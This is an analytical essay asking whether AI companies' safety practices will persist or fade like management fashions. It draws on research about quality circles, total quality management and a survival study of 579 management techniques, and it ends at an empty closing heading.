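# Will AI companies' safety practices last? Evidence from management fashions and other corporate programmes

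## What a management fashion is and what it would mean for AI safety

A management fashion is a short-lived, shared belief that a technique is at the forefront of good management. Consultancies, business authors, the business press and business schools spread the belief, companies adopt the technique, and some years later attention moves to another. Quality circles, small groups of workers who met to discuss how to improve a product, went through this cycle in the 1980s. Other practices also began as novelties but lasted, such as having a personnel department, which hardly any large company now questions.

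The same question arises about AI safety. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have taken up four practices, mostly since 2023:

- They publish safety frameworks, policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them.
- They staff dedicated safety teams, whose main task is to assess or reduce risks from the company's own AI.
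- They test models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour before release.
- They let outside organisations assess their models and safeguards.

Suppose a co-founder of one of these companies sponsors a new safety team and promises it computing power. A year later the co-founder leaves, and the company dissolves the team and moves its members to other departments. OpenAI's Superalignment team ended roughly this way in 2024. An outsider who knows only this cannot tell what happened to the work. The company may have lost interest in it, the members may be doing the same work in their new departments, or management may have stopped listening to them long before the team closed.

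### How a fashion rises and falls

Eric Abrahamson, a management scholar at Columbia University, developed the theory of management fashion. Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, began by criticising research on how innovations spread, most of which assumed that an innovation benefits whoever adopts it. That assumption made it hard to study when inefficient techniques spread or when companies reject efficient ones. Abrahamson (1996), in *Management Fashion*, then set out a mechanism for management fashions.

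It starts from ignorance, because often nobody knows for certain which goals a manager should pursue or how to reach them most efficiently. Owners, employees and other stakeholders still expect rational management and may withdraw their support if they do not see it. Managers therefore use, or at least appear to use, techniques that their stakeholders believe to be rational.

Stakeholders also expect managers to keep adopting newer and better methods, by standards that change over time (quality in one period, speed or flexibility in another). Fashions are short-lived because progress would seem to have stopped if everyone went on believing in the same technique. Even a technique that works therefore cannot stay in fashion for long.

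These expectations create a market, and fashion setters supply it. They invent techniques or rediscover forgotten ones, select those they think managers will want, and publish a case for them. The case has to persuade managers that they face a serious gap in performance and that the technique is the efficient way to close it. The evidence can be anything from a few success stories to a properly tested theory. Fashion setters keep competing to offer the next technique first, because those who are late look behind the times and lose support.

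A technique then loses popularity for several reasons. Its results fall short of the promises, and enthusiastic articles give way to critical ones. Abrahamson and Gregory Fairchild argued in 1999 that people who sell management ideas also profit from debunking a technique that is about to become established, because they can then sell its successor. High-status companies adopt a technique partly to stand apart, so they need a new one once lower-status companies have copied it. Finally, some techniques favour one side of a trade-off that nobody can resolve. A company centralises, finds that its divisions have lost their autonomy, decentralises, and finds that it has lost control. This can happen without any consultant encouraging it. The pattern carries over to AI quite easily, since a developer that weighs caution against speed of release could alternate between them in the same way.

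A fashionable technique can still be useful. Abrahamson gives the example of job enrichment, a fashion based on solid research, and argues that managers also follow fashions because they want to learn how to deal with real problems. Abrahamson (1996) replied to his critics in *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths* that fashions deserve serious attention "precisely because they are not only sociopsychological phenomena". Testing AI models before release could be both an effective safeguard and a fashion, in which case companies might drop it for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

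He also excludes some rises and falls in popularity from the theory. If companies adopt a technique because a regulator orders them to, and drop it when the order is withdrawn, the technique was not a fashion. The same is true if they drop it because the problem it addressed has gone away. So if a developer stopped running a test because a law had lapsed, or because better safeguards had made the test pointless, that would not be evidence that AI safety was a fashion.

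The 1996 article is mostly theory. It offers nine propositions for others to test, and Abrahamson admits that virtually nothing is known about how fashion setters choose among techniques. His evidence is largely counts of articles. One count, on employee stock ownership, shows three swings between 1914 and 1986, so an idea that goes out of fashion may well come back. But article counts measure attention, and companies may keep using a technique long after journalists stop writing about it.

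### How a practice becomes permanent

The rival theory concerns institutionalisation, in which people come to take a practice for granted and hardly consider dropping it. Meyer and Rowan (1977) laid its foundation in *Institutionalized Organizations* by separating an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and programmes) from its staff's daily work. They argued that organisations adopt the structures society regards as proper, and gain legitimacy, money and stability from doing so, whether or not the structures make the work more efficient. In one of their examples, a company needs safety rules, a safety department and a safety programme to avoid looking negligent, and a No Smoking sign serves that purpose even if nobody enforces it.

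Structures that organisations adopt for the sake of appearances often get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations usually solve this by decoupling, which means keeping the structure but letting staff work as they see fit, leaving a gap between policy and conduct. Managers delegate to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. In their example, hospitals promise to treat patients, not to cure them. Decoupled organisations also try to minimise inspection, and outside bodies frequently cooperate by accepting credentials and paperwork at face value. On this account, outside assessment of AI companies would threaten a decoupled safety programme only if the assessors could see the work itself and not just the documents.

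Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker's 1983 study of civil service reform in American cities found that a city's own characteristics predicted adoption early on but lost their predictive power as the reform spread. This suggests that early adopters had practical reasons, while later ones followed because cities were by then expected to have a civil service. Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, turned this into a general account of how the reasons for adoption change over time.

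At first, a few organisations with a similar problem each devise their own solution. These arrangements are fragile and sometimes last only as long as one person stays in a post. Next, a wider consensus forms that the practice is worth having. Champions help by defining a general problem and arguing that the practice solves it. Quality circles and employee assistance programmes had reached this point. Many practices get no further, and these end up looking like fads. A few survive several generations of staff, until newcomers take them for granted. Examples include academic tenure and the serving of drinks on aeroplanes.

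To get that far, a practice probably needs little organised opposition, advocates who keep promoting it and a strong link to the results people want. A weak link may be enough if the advocates stay active. When the intended result is remote and hard to demonstrate, organisations tend to switch to newer alternatives if switching is easy. This is a problem for AI safety practices, which are partly meant to prevent rare disasters, because a year without a disaster is weak evidence that they work. If Tolbert and Zucker are right, the survival of these practices depends more on advocates and on whatever makes the practices hard to remove.

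Meyer and Rowan disagree with Tolbert and Zucker about decoupling, and the disagreement affects how long we should expect a safety team to last if management ignores it. Meyer and Rowan would expect the team to last for as long as outsiders expect a responsible company to have one. Tolbert and Zucker doubt that a structure with no effect on behaviour is institutionalised at all. They ask how it could keep its symbolic value once everybody knows that it does nothing, and they point out that no one had shown empty structures to be as cheap to create as Meyer and Rowan's argument requires. If Tolbert and Zucker are right, an ignored safety team probably won't last.

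The theories conflict more basically over what happens once a practice has become popular. Institutional theory predicts that it will stay, and fashion theory predicts that it will go. Aksom (2022), in *Reconciling conflicting predictions about transience and persistence of management concepts*, argues that most new management concepts never become popular, but that the few that do will settle in. The press then stops covering them because they are no longer news, so a fall in coverage can be a sign of success. This is a useful warning about relying on article counts, but it doesn't explain every fall in coverage, since companies did give up quality circles when articles about them dwindled. Only evidence of use can show whether a practice has settled in or been abandoned.

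### Adopting a practice and entrenching it

Most research on how practices spread stops at adoption. Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010) observed that the standard models explain a good deal about why an organisation first takes up a practice but little about what happens to it afterwards. Gerald Zeitz, Vikas Mittal and Brian McAulay had proposed addressing this gap in 1999 by distinguishing adoption from entrenchment. A practice is entrenched when it is so embedded that the organisation is unlikely to abandon it.

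According to Perkmann and Spicer (2008), in *How are management fashions institutionalized?*, a practice can become entrenched through models that others imitate, a culture that people identify with, education, regulation or other coercion, and technical evidence that it improves performance. The signs of entrenchment are formal rules, compatibility with the organisation's other practices, depth, a fit with the organisation's wider strategy, and other activities that depend on the practice.

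A frontier developer has adopted pre-release testing as soon as it has tested one model and published the results. Testing would be entrenched if a written procedure required it, engineers planned release dates around it, and the people who decide on security measures or sign contracts with customers could not do their jobs without the results. Dropping the tests would then disrupt several departments, whatever a new chief executive thought of testing.

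Perkmann and Spicer say the scheme doesn't explain who entrenches a practice. They reviewed 26 empirical works on how management practices spread and sorted the efforts described in them into three kinds. Political work wins allies and gets rules written. Technical work turns a loose idea into models, standards and training courses. Cultural work ties the practice to wider values and to people's identities, most often by building a profession around it. American personnel management shows the effect of political work. The occupation escaped decline after the Second World War because it was in charge of tasks that the government required, such as unemployment insurance and safety regulation.

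Based on these studies, they propose that a fashion is more likely to become an institution if its promoters combine all three kinds of work, if they bring different skills, and if the work accumulates over time instead of coming in a single burst. American management methods took hold in post-war Europe with the help of Marshall aid, US government lobbying, new business schools, and the new identity of the professional manager. The "excellence" movement of the 1980s had famous authors and bestselling books, but nobody turned it into rigorous standards or a recognisable job, and it faded. Business process reengineering, the redesign of a company's workflows from scratch, had detailed technical models but few associations or professional identities behind it. It had a large effect on companies in the 1990s and then subsided.

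The comparison is only suggestive. Perkmann and Spicer already knew which fashions had lasted when they looked for the work behind them, and a practice that companies find useful will attract lobbyists, standard-writers and professional associations anyway. They offer their propositions for others to test. Their review still bears directly on the team with the departing co-founder, because no single sponsor coordinated the effort in the cases they examined. Toyota developed lean production and let visitors watch it, but consultants, academics and interest groups did most of the promoting. A safety team supported only by one executive has no such outside work to fall back on.

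### Four outcomes, and why names mislead

A practice can lose its name, its content, both or neither. The same imaginary safety team can illustrate these four outcomes.

| Outcome | The name | The activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | Ends | Ends | The company closes the team and moves its members to product work. |
| Decay | Continues | Weakens | The team still exists, but it has half the staff and its reports arrive after the release. |
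| Relabelling | Changes | Continues | The company closes the team, and a new "preparedness" department runs the same tests with the same people. |
| Survival | Continues | Continues | The team runs its tests under its third head, and the results still delay releases. |

A policy decays when it gradually loses the effect it once had. This differs from decoupling, because a policy can be decoupled from practice on the day the company publishes it.

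Someone who counts names will record both abandonment and relabelling as endings, and both decay and survival as successes. The count gets relabelling and decay wrong, and there is no reason to think that the two errors cancel. It will make safety work look more fragile than it is where companies reorganise often, and sturdier than it is where they keep their published policies but quietly cut the staff behind them. New names can also mislead. Abrahamson notes that fashion setters often present old techniques as new, so a practice that seems to have started last year may have a long history under another name.

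Better evidence would show how many people do the work, whether they finish it before the decision it is supposed to inform, and whether their findings have ever changed that decision. Outsiders can rarely see much of this, which is why so many studies of management fashion counted articles instead.

### Where the fashion model fits AI companies badly

Abrahamson had in mind thousands of companies that buy ideas from a large industry of consultants and authors, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. In a group that small, one company adopting or dropping a practice changes the total by a large fraction. A bell-shaped adoption curve therefore means little, and the evidence has to come from following each company separately.

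Consultants also matter less, because frontier developers largely devise their safety practices themselves, and the pressure to adopt them comes from their own researchers, rival developers, non-profits that study AI risk, and governments. Abrahamson's theory partly covers this, since he accepts that managers may create most new techniques and that admired managers can set fashions. But the financial motive for discrediting a technique is missing. A consultancy earns money by replacing last year's method with a new one, while a non-profit that has spent years promoting safety frameworks has good reason to keep defending them. If these practices fade, the more likely causes are competition between developers, the cost of delay and a change of leadership.

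Few companies follow AI safety practices, which makes the practices more likely to last in some ways and less likely in others. Tolbert and Zucker report that a practice is more likely to become fully institutionalised when large, well-connected organisations adopt it early, and they expect the same when its advocates have to convince only a narrow range of organisations. AI safety practices meet both conditions. But a practice that only five companies follow is more vulnerable to changes of leadership than one that thousands follow, and it may not survive the departure of two chief executives.

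## Quality circles and total quality management

A quality circle was a group of people from the same workplace who met regularly. They might count defective parts on a check sheet, chart the likely causes, try a fix and present the results to managers and other circles. Large American companies took up quality circles around 1980 and mostly dropped them within about seven years. Abrahamson uses them as his main example of a management fashion.

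Quality circles began in Japan in 1962. Japanese manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control after the Second World War, and factory supervisors wanted a magazine about it that was easier to follow than the engineers' journals. Ogawa's *Cooperation for Problem-Solving* (2022) describes the first circles as study sessions in which supervisors and skilled workers used the new magazine to learn the methods. The Union of Japanese Scientists and Engineers promoted the circles and set up a national register. By the end of 1987, companies had registered 264,899 circles with more than two million members, according to *Continuous Improvement*, a survey of the Japanese movement.

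American managers became interested in quality circles when they were losing markets to Japanese competitors. Cole (1991), in *Strategies For Learning*, compared small-group programmes in the United States, Japan and Sweden. He traced many of them to a crisis of confidence among managers whose companies had lost their competitive position or feared losing it, and he noticed that managers' commitment was often faddish. In June 1980 NBC broadcast the television programme *If Japan Can, Why Can't We?*, which presented Japanese circles as a way for workers to take part in management. It also made the quality expert W. Edwards Deming widely known in the United States, long after he had helped bring quality control to Japan.

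### Adoption and abandonment in American companies

Abrahamson used three sources to trace the adoption and abandonment of quality circles in America. The New York Stock Exchange reported in 1982 that nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees had adopted circles since 1980. The organisational researchers Lawler and Mohrman estimated in 1985 that 90% of the Fortune 500, *Fortune* magazine's list of the largest American companies, had adopted them in the same period, and predicted that their use would soon decline. Castorina and Wood published a survey in 1988 indicating that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that adopted circles in the 1980s had abandoned them by 1987.

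If both Fortune 500 figures are right, at most about 90 of the 500 companies still had circles in 1987. But the figures are rough, because they come from different researchers and "adopting" could mean anything from a trial in one plant to a company-wide programme. Some of the companies that abandoned circles were probably just ending small trials, which is less striking than dropping an established practice.

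Publications about quality circles followed a similar curve. The yearly number of articles about them in ABI Inform, a database of business periodicals, grew quickly in the early 1980s, began to fall after 1983 and was back at its earlier level by 1986. Abrahamson also found that the annual proceedings of the International Association of Quality Circles, a body of practitioners and consultants, got thicker and then thinner again.

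### Enthusiasm first, analysis later

Abrahamson and Fairchild studied this wave more closely in 1999. They tracked how much people wrote about quality circles and compared how often emotional words and words of reasoned argument appeared at different stages.

On their account, three things had to coincide for the fashion to take off. First, the business community had to share a strong sense of threat or opportunity, and Japanese competition created one. Second, people under that strain had to reason in a simplified way. For example, a 1981 article argued that circles had worked in Japan, that Japan's industrial supremacy showed this, and that many American companies were now trying them too. Third, the previous fashion, job enrichment (giving workers less routine jobs), had to collapse and leave room for a new one.

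Abrahamson and Fairchild found that a particular combination of forces, some inside the market for management ideas and some outside it, triggered each stage of the wave. They did not find one general cause for its rise or its fall. The wave's length also depended on when different kinds of promoters joined and left. In *Where do management fashions come from, and how long do they stay?*, Spell counted publications on quality circles and four other techniques and found evidence that promoters join in sequence, as the popular press tended to take up a fashion before academic journals did.

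Writing about quality circles also changed, from enthusiastic, emotional and poorly reasoned while interest was rising to calmer and more qualified as it fell. Abrahamson and Fairchild call this pattern superstitious learning, in which people draw confident lessons that their experience doesn't support. Most companies therefore decided to adopt circles when the available advice was at its worst, and interest was already falling by the time more careful analysis appeared.

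Their method scored single words regardless of context, so an article warning readers not to expect a miracle could score as enthusiastic. But this error seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because it would have to change systematically between the rise and the fall.

### Total quality management

In Japan, circles were one part of a company-wide system of quality control. American companies adopted the circles first and the wider system a few years later, under the name total quality management (TQM). This order may help explain why so many circles failed. A group of machine operators can find the cause of a defect but still need engineers or purchasing managers to remove it.

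Under TQM, employees at every level are expected to keep improving quality. The approach combines statistical quality control and better work processes with teamwork, training and more authority for the employees closest to the work. Much of what quality circles did therefore fit within TQM.

TQM also had stronger backing than circles had. *Crossing the management fashion border* (Jung and Lee, 2016) describes how large buyers, including Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and the Department of Defense, introduced quality programmes and asked their suppliers to do the same. This created demand for common principles for judging the programmes. The US government responded in 1987 by creating the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, and winners such as Motorola and Xerox became models for other companies.

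Applications for the award peaked in 1991 and press attention peaked a year later. Managers were complaining about overheads, bureaucracy, slow decisions and heavy workloads. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Consulting* describes two companies that had problems even after winning quality prizes. Wallace Company won the Baldrige award in 1990 and filed for bankruptcy in early 1992. Florida Power & Light, which in 1989 became the first company outside Japan to win the Deming Prize, later simplified its costly TQM system and replaced its chief executive. The article also cites a survey of 500 American firms by the consultancy Arthur D. Little, in which only about a third believed their quality programmes had significantly affected their competitiveness.

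### Talk and use

Zbaracki (1998), in *The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management*, used in-depth interviews in several organisations to compare what people said about TQM with what they did, and found that the two often differed. Adopters chose and adapted the themes that suited them, and their accounts of TQM then became part of the public discussion from which other companies learned. A manager who read about another company's success might therefore be reading about a programme that barely resembled TQM.

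George Easton and Sherry Jarrell found the same gap while preparing a study of TQM's financial effects, published in 1998. They searched annual reports, news releases and award records for signs of TQM and approached 207 companies that seemed to have a programme. Fourteen declined to take part, and 17 of the remaining 193 turned out to have no TQM system. Easton, a former senior examiner for the Baldrige award, interviewed a manager at each of the others, and he and Jarrell judged that another 53 companies had not made an adequate effort. More than a third of the 193 therefore had no serious programme, and companies without one may also have been more likely to decline to take part.

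Hospitals' reasons for adopting TQM changed over time. *Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) combined survey and archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters customised TQM to make their own hospitals more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy, measured by a national accreditation body's ratings, from adopting the standard form. This fits the pattern that Tolbert and Zucker found in city governments. The hospital study also shows that the practice itself can change as it spreads, from a version fitted to local problems to one that inspectors will recognise.

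Hospitals are an unusual case, however, because they can't easily ignore their accreditors. Kennedy and Fiss (2009), in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, also questioned such a neat division between early and late adopters. They argued that economic and social considerations interact in both groups, and that much depends on how decision-makers interpret their situation. A late adopter can want both a better rating and fewer medical errors.

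### What companies and their chief executives gained

Accreditation can't explain why an oil company or a carmaker would want to be known for TQM. Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, looked for the rewards in 100 of the largest American industrial companies. They used three measures:

- how many press articles linked a company with quality programmes, work teams or employee empowerment, relative to its size;
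- what share of the company's total press coverage those articles made up;
- whether Easton and Jarrell had judged its TQM programme to be serious, which was true of 36 of the 100.

None of the three predicted improved financial performance over three to five years. But all three predicted a better score in *Fortune*'s yearly survey of executives, directors and financial analysts, even after Staw and Epstein adjusted for company size, financial results and earlier reputation. Respondents also rated these companies as more innovative and better managed, but did not rate them higher on financial questions such as soundness or the use of assets, where they had figures to rely on.

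Chief executives' salaries and bonuses rose more when the press associated their companies with popular techniques. In two of three tests, press coverage predicted higher pay even after Staw and Epstein accounted for actual use of TQM. Actual use also had a separate effect on both pay and reputation, so boards and outsiders were not responding to publicity alone. Long-term pay, which usually depends on meeting performance targets, showed no effect. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* describes later research that similarly found that when large companies invested in fashionable computer systems, their reputations and their chief executives' pay could increase the following year.

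These are correlations, and a capable chief executive might both attract good press and negotiate a higher salary. Staw and Epstein also point out that company-wide profits are a crude measure. A programme that cut defects in one division might not show up in them.

Even so, the pattern suggests why a technique can spread without paying for itself and then disappear. The executive who introduces a new programme gets credit for being up to date. An executive who maintains a ten-year-old programme is unlikely to get the same credit, particularly if a predecessor started it. An AI company's chief executive could face much the same incentives with a safety programme.

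### What remained after the boom

When the TQM boom ended, many of its promoters left, but some companies kept using it. David and Strang (2006), in *When fashion is fleeting*, tracked the consulting firms that sold TQM services. During the boom these were mostly generalists with weak links to technical quality control. After the bust, specialists with quality-control expertise made up a growing share of the market. A company that hired a TQM consultant in the late 1990s may therefore have got better advice than one that hired at the peak. *TQM Fades PDQ*, a short press report on the research in Governing, quotes the researchers' term "fashion surfers" for the opportunistic consultants.

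Many of those opportunists could move into business process reengineering, which was already a consulting business worth an estimated $51 billion in the United States in 1996. Jung and Lee studied which TQM consultancies added reengineering to their services between 1992 and 2004. Early on, the main influence on that decision was other consultancies. A firm's own skills mattered more once reengineering was itself in decline. Demand for TQM shrank slowly and had not disappeared by the mid-2000s. Companies that had already invested heavily in it kept trying to make it work, and others still adopted it in the hope of repeating the prizewinners' success.

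According to Staw and Epstein, Cole argued in his 1999 book *Managing Quality Fads* that TQM programmes, despite some overzealous claims, had contributed to an unmistakable rise in the quality of American products. The quality gap between American and Japanese goods had narrowed, as had the differences among American makers of cars and computer chips.

This is compatible with the finding that TQM did nothing for financial performance. If every carmaker reduces its defects, buyers get better cars but no carmaker gains an advantage over the rest. Staw and Epstein compared companies with one another, so they could not have detected an improvement that all the companies shared. Cole's evidence, however, doesn't establish that quality programmes caused the improvement. American quality might have risen anyway, because companies that made bad products lost sales to Japanese competitors whether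 or not they had a quality programme.

Abrahamson later moved away from treating each fashion as an isolated episode. In 2008 he and Micki Eisenman counted words in 12,174 abstracts of articles about five successive techniques: management by objectives, job enrichment, quality circles, TQM and reengineering. They compared "rational" words, which concern subjects such as measurement, work processes and financial rewards, with "normative" words, which concern employees' thoughts, feelings and relationships. There were 1.2 rational words for each normative word in abstracts about job enrichment, 1.3 for quality circles, 1.8 for TQM and 2.2 for reengineering. The ratio changed from one fashion to the next but hardly at all while each one lasted. Abrahamson and Eisenman concluded that successive fashions can add up to a lasting trend in how managers think.

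They also found that fashions that directly followed one another shared less vocabulary than fashions further apart in time. They think this is because each new technique had to sound different from the one it replaced. If so, managers and journalists probably overestimate how much each technique differs from the one before it.

This is fairly thin evidence of a lasting trend. The ratio for management by objectives, the oldest of the five techniques, was 2.3, so by the time of reengineering the language had returned roughly to where it started. Four techniques moving in one direction could be half of a cycle. Word counts also can't show whether a company that dropped its circles and adopted TQM kept the same groups meeting.

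### Why circles lasted longer in Japan

Ogawa reports a Japanese government survey of workplaces that had quality circles or similar groups. At companies with at least 5,000 employees, the share of workplaces with them fell from 83.7% in 1984 to 42.8% in 2004. At companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees, it fell from 74.8% to 55.9%. Circles declined in Japan too, but over decades, and many companies still had them in 2020.

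Cole was sceptical of the popular explanation that group work suits the Japanese and not individualistic Americans, and put more weight on the national organisations that helped companies to run small groups. He cited a large survey in which Japanese employees were only slightly more likely than American ones to favour working in groups, and noted that Japanese firms worked hard to tailor training and pay rises to the individual.

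Ogawa's history supports him. Japanese circles had standard tools, a monthly magazine, training courses and regional competitions where the best groups presented their work. By 2020 the national promotional body had nine chapters and 36 district offices, run mainly by member companies' employees as part of their assigned duties. American circles also had an association, so an association alone was not enough. The Japanese network was older, and companies put their own staff into it.

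Some circles deteriorated despite this support. In 2004 the movement's magazine ran a frank series on its problems. One participant recalled that close to half of the presentations he saw had felt contrived, even in the 1970s, and others described circles that kept meeting although nobody expected anything from them. This is decay by the definitions used here, and it began while adoption was still rising. At one company that suspended its programme, a manufacturing manager found that quality problems increased and that he had to apologise to customers in person. The company brought the circles back. The magazine exists to promote circles, so it had a strong incentive to print this story, but the story does show how a manager might discover that a dull routine had been useful.

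Companies also dropped circles that had not decayed. At Toshiba's Yanagi-cho factory, the groups that presented their work used an average of 0.4 analytical methods in the early 1970s and about four in the 1990s. The share of these groups that wrote their solutions into standard procedures or checklists for everyday work rose from about 10% in the late 1980s to about 90% in the 1990s. These were presumably the better groups, but they were getting more skilled and more closely tied to daily operations. Toshiba nevertheless ended its circles throughout the company in 1998 and introduced Six Sigma, an American programme that drew on Japanese quality control.

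The separate group with its own name and meetings was the easiest part of a quality circle programme to cancel, both in Japan and in America. Teamwork and employee participation returned in TQM, and the aim of reducing defects carried over into Six Sigma. At Yanagi-cho, solutions written into the operating instructions no longer needed a circle to sustain them. The parts that survived had other support, such as customers who required a quality programme, specialists who made a living from the methods, or a written procedure that workers followed every day.

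Individual managers could still keep circles going. When Toshiba officially replaced its circles in 1998, the head of manufacturing at its Himeji semiconductor plant kept them because he thought they improved motivation, training and job satisfaction. They were still running there in 2004.

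## How long 579 management techniques survived

Researchers picked quality circles and TQM partly because so many companies had taken them up and then lost interest, so these famous cases can't show how long a management technique usually lasts. Abrahamson, Chang and colleagues (2015) tried to find out in *Clashing Fashions and Institutions* by following 579 techniques. For each one, they recorded the first and last year between 1971 and 2012 in which business publications carried an article about it.

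The study measured the hazard rate, the chance that a surviving technique will disappear in the next period. If 50 techniques reach their tenth year and five disappear during it, the hazard rate for that year is 10%, however many disappeared earlier.

Fashion theory and institutional theory predict opposite trends in this rate, and Abrahamson and colleagues added a third possibility:

- **The risk rises with age.** An old technique stands in the way of its successor, so fashion setters have more and more reason to discredit it.
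- **The risk falls with age.** People take a technique more for granted every year. Employee vacations were once a novelty, like company churches and company towns, and today hardly anyone thinks of them as a management technique.
- **The risk rises and then falls.** Fashion setters can launch a replacement quickly, while people need many years to take a technique for granted. Fashion therefore dominates at first and institutionalisation later.

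In the third case, the two forces nearly balance during a middle period. Abrahamson and colleagues call this period mid-life uncertainty because small differences may then decide whether a technique survives.

### A peak at about 18 years

The data came from ABI/INFORM, the database that also supplied the article counts for quality circles. In an average year it covered more than 2,000 publications, whose articles its editors tag with labels from a thesaurus. The 579 techniques are the most specific labels for accounting, finance, marketing and other business functions. A technique's age was counted from the year of its first article. Business process reengineering, for example, first appeared in 1992 and still had articles in 2012, so it counted as 21 years old.

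The results supported the third hypothesis. A model in which risk could only rise or only fall with age fitted no better than one without age. A model that allowed a curve fitted significantly better, and its risk peaked at 18 years. That age is approximate, because a tiny change in one coefficient moves the peak by years. The published coefficients, 0.129 for age and −0.004 for age squared, put the peak at 0.129 / (2 × 0.004), or about 16 years, and rounding can explain the gap.

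Abrahamson and colleagues then estimated a separate hazard rate for each of three age bands: 7.87% for techniques under 12 years old, 14.00% for those between 12 and 24, and 6.34% for those over 24. The middle rate differed significantly from each of the others. But they had centred the middle band on 18 years because the first model, using the same data, put the peak there. The second model therefore describes the pattern in more detail but does not test it independently.

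### Why the percentages are not yearly odds

The study covered 17,717 technique-years (one technique followed for one year), and 122 techniques disappeared, a raw rate of 122 / 17,717, or about 0.7% a year. The other 457, or 79%, were still in print when the data ended. The middle figure therefore cannot mean that one technique in seven disappears every year between the ages of 12 and 24.

Each age band contains roughly a third of the technique-years. If the three percentages were ordinary yearly chances of disappearing, they would imply about 1,640 disappearances, nearly three times the number of techniques.

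The discrepancy comes from a control variable. The model has this form, where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x:

hazard rate = exp(age coefficient − 0.572 × articles in the previous year + an adjustment for the business function)

The exponentials of the three age coefficients (−2.542, −1.966 and −2.757) are 0.079, 0.140 and 0.063, which are the published percentages. The percentages therefore leave out the rest of the formula. This amounts to setting the article variable to zero, so they describe techniques that had almost dropped out of print.

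For a technique with more coverage the risk is lower, but how much lower depends on the scale of the article variable. The table calls it only the number of articles. It could be the plain count, or the logarithm of the count, which researchers often use when a few values are enormous. Here the yearly counts ran from 1 to 9,161, with a mean of 92, so a logarithm seems likelier. The two readings give very different yearly risks, leaving the adjustment for business function aside:

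| Articles in the previous year | Under 12 years | 12 to 24 years | Over 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, if the variable is a logarithm | 7.9% | 14.0% | 6.3% |
| 10, if a logarithm | 2.1% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| 92, if a logarithm | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 1, if a plain count | 4.4% | 7.9% | 3.6% |
| 10, if a plain count | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.02% |

The study found that, at any given level of coverage, a technique in the middle age band was about 1.8 times as likely to disappear as a younger one and 2.2 times as likely as an older one.

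### Names in print and practices in use

This study counted a technique as having disappeared only when articles about it stopped altogether. By that strict definition, reengineering was still surviving in 2012, long after its boom had ended. *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* (Denrell and Kovács, 2015) reports that Abrahamson's data on quality circles still included 13 articles for 1986, when most of the large companies that had adopted circles were giving them up. Abrahamson and colleagues got consistent results with thresholds of up to five articles a year, but quality circles would still have counted as surviving in 1986 under those thresholds. The peak at 18 years therefore probably comes well after companies are most likely to drop a practice.

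Abrahamson and Reuben (2014) found that, for 25 techniques between 1993 and 2004, the number of articles about a technique correlated with the number of organisations that reported using it. But Madsen and Stenheim reviewed the field's methods in *Doing research on 'management fashions'* (2013) and concluded that publication counts are a poor proxy for what organisations do. Surveys also provide little information about what a company does under a technique's label, because they usually record adoption as a yes or no.

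If Aksom is right that coverage of a technique falls once it is established, the study may count the most firmly established techniques as dead.

### Which techniques got into the sample

Abrahamson and colleagues presented the large sample as a remedy for the habit of studying only successful innovations. The remedy is partial, because the sample includes only techniques that had a term in the database's thesaurus. ProQuest (2009), the database's publisher, said that its editors watch for emerging business trends and add about 150 terms a year. They would be unlikely to add a term for an idea that a few companies tried without attracting notice.

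Unpopular ideas are far more common than popular ones, and leaving them out of a study can reverse its apparent findings. Denrell and Kovács followed all 662,868 words that first appeared in the *New York Times* archive after 1989 and found that 63% were mentioned only once. Many of these were misspellings and other words that had no chance of becoming popular, so the figure is weak evidence about management techniques in particular. Across all the words, a rise in mentions one year tended to lower the number expected the next year. Among only the 977 words that had become popular and then faded, a rise seemed to predict more mentions.

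The same two researchers later applied this broader approach to management ideas in *The Ecology of Management Concepts* (2020). They used keywords from *Harvard Business Review* between 1922 and 2010, 16,613 of them according to an article by Denrell for Warwick Business School. Resembling ideas that were already popular helped new concepts gain attention, but was a disadvantage for concepts that had become very popular. Findings about established techniques may therefore be wrong for new ones.

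The thesaurus may also lead the study to understate how often techniques disappeared in their early years. ProQuest said that it applies new terms to older articles as well as new ones. If the editors add a label in a technique's eighth year and tag everything published since its first, the data include seven years in which the technique could not have disappeared, because it would never have got a label if it had. The more often the editors did this with management techniques, the more the study understates early disappearances.

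### Doubts about the curve

The ages of the oldest techniques are unknown. Abrahamson and colleagues counted a technique's age from its first article in their database, which begins in 1971, so a technique that companies had used since 1900 would be counted as new. Denrell and Kovács avoided this problem by discarding every word that appeared in the first five years of their archive. Techniques had to appear by the late 1980s to reach the oldest band, and many of those may have been well established before 1971. The low risk in that band could partly reflect how durable those techniques already were.

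The database also grew, and by 2009 it covered more than 4,000 journals, about twice the average that Abrahamson and colleagues give for the whole period. A larger database is more likely to contain at least one article about a half-forgotten technique, and techniques were oldest in the years when the database was largest. The type of publication also matters. *Popular concepts and the business management press* (Rüling, 2005) found that coverage of TQM, lean production, outsourcing and reengineering over 18 years followed different patterns in different types of publication.

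Even if the curve is real, its cause is uncertain. The study didn't measure how hard consultants worked to discredit a technique or how far managers took it for granted, but inferred both from the shape of the curve. A simpler explanation is that the model compares techniques with the same number of articles in the previous year, without accounting for whether their coverage was growing or shrinking. A two-year-old technique with three articles may be gaining coverage, while a 15-year-old one is more likely to be losing it. A 35-year-old one may be a small specialism that gets about three articles every year. These differences alone could make the risk rise and then fall.

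### What follows for a practice about three years old

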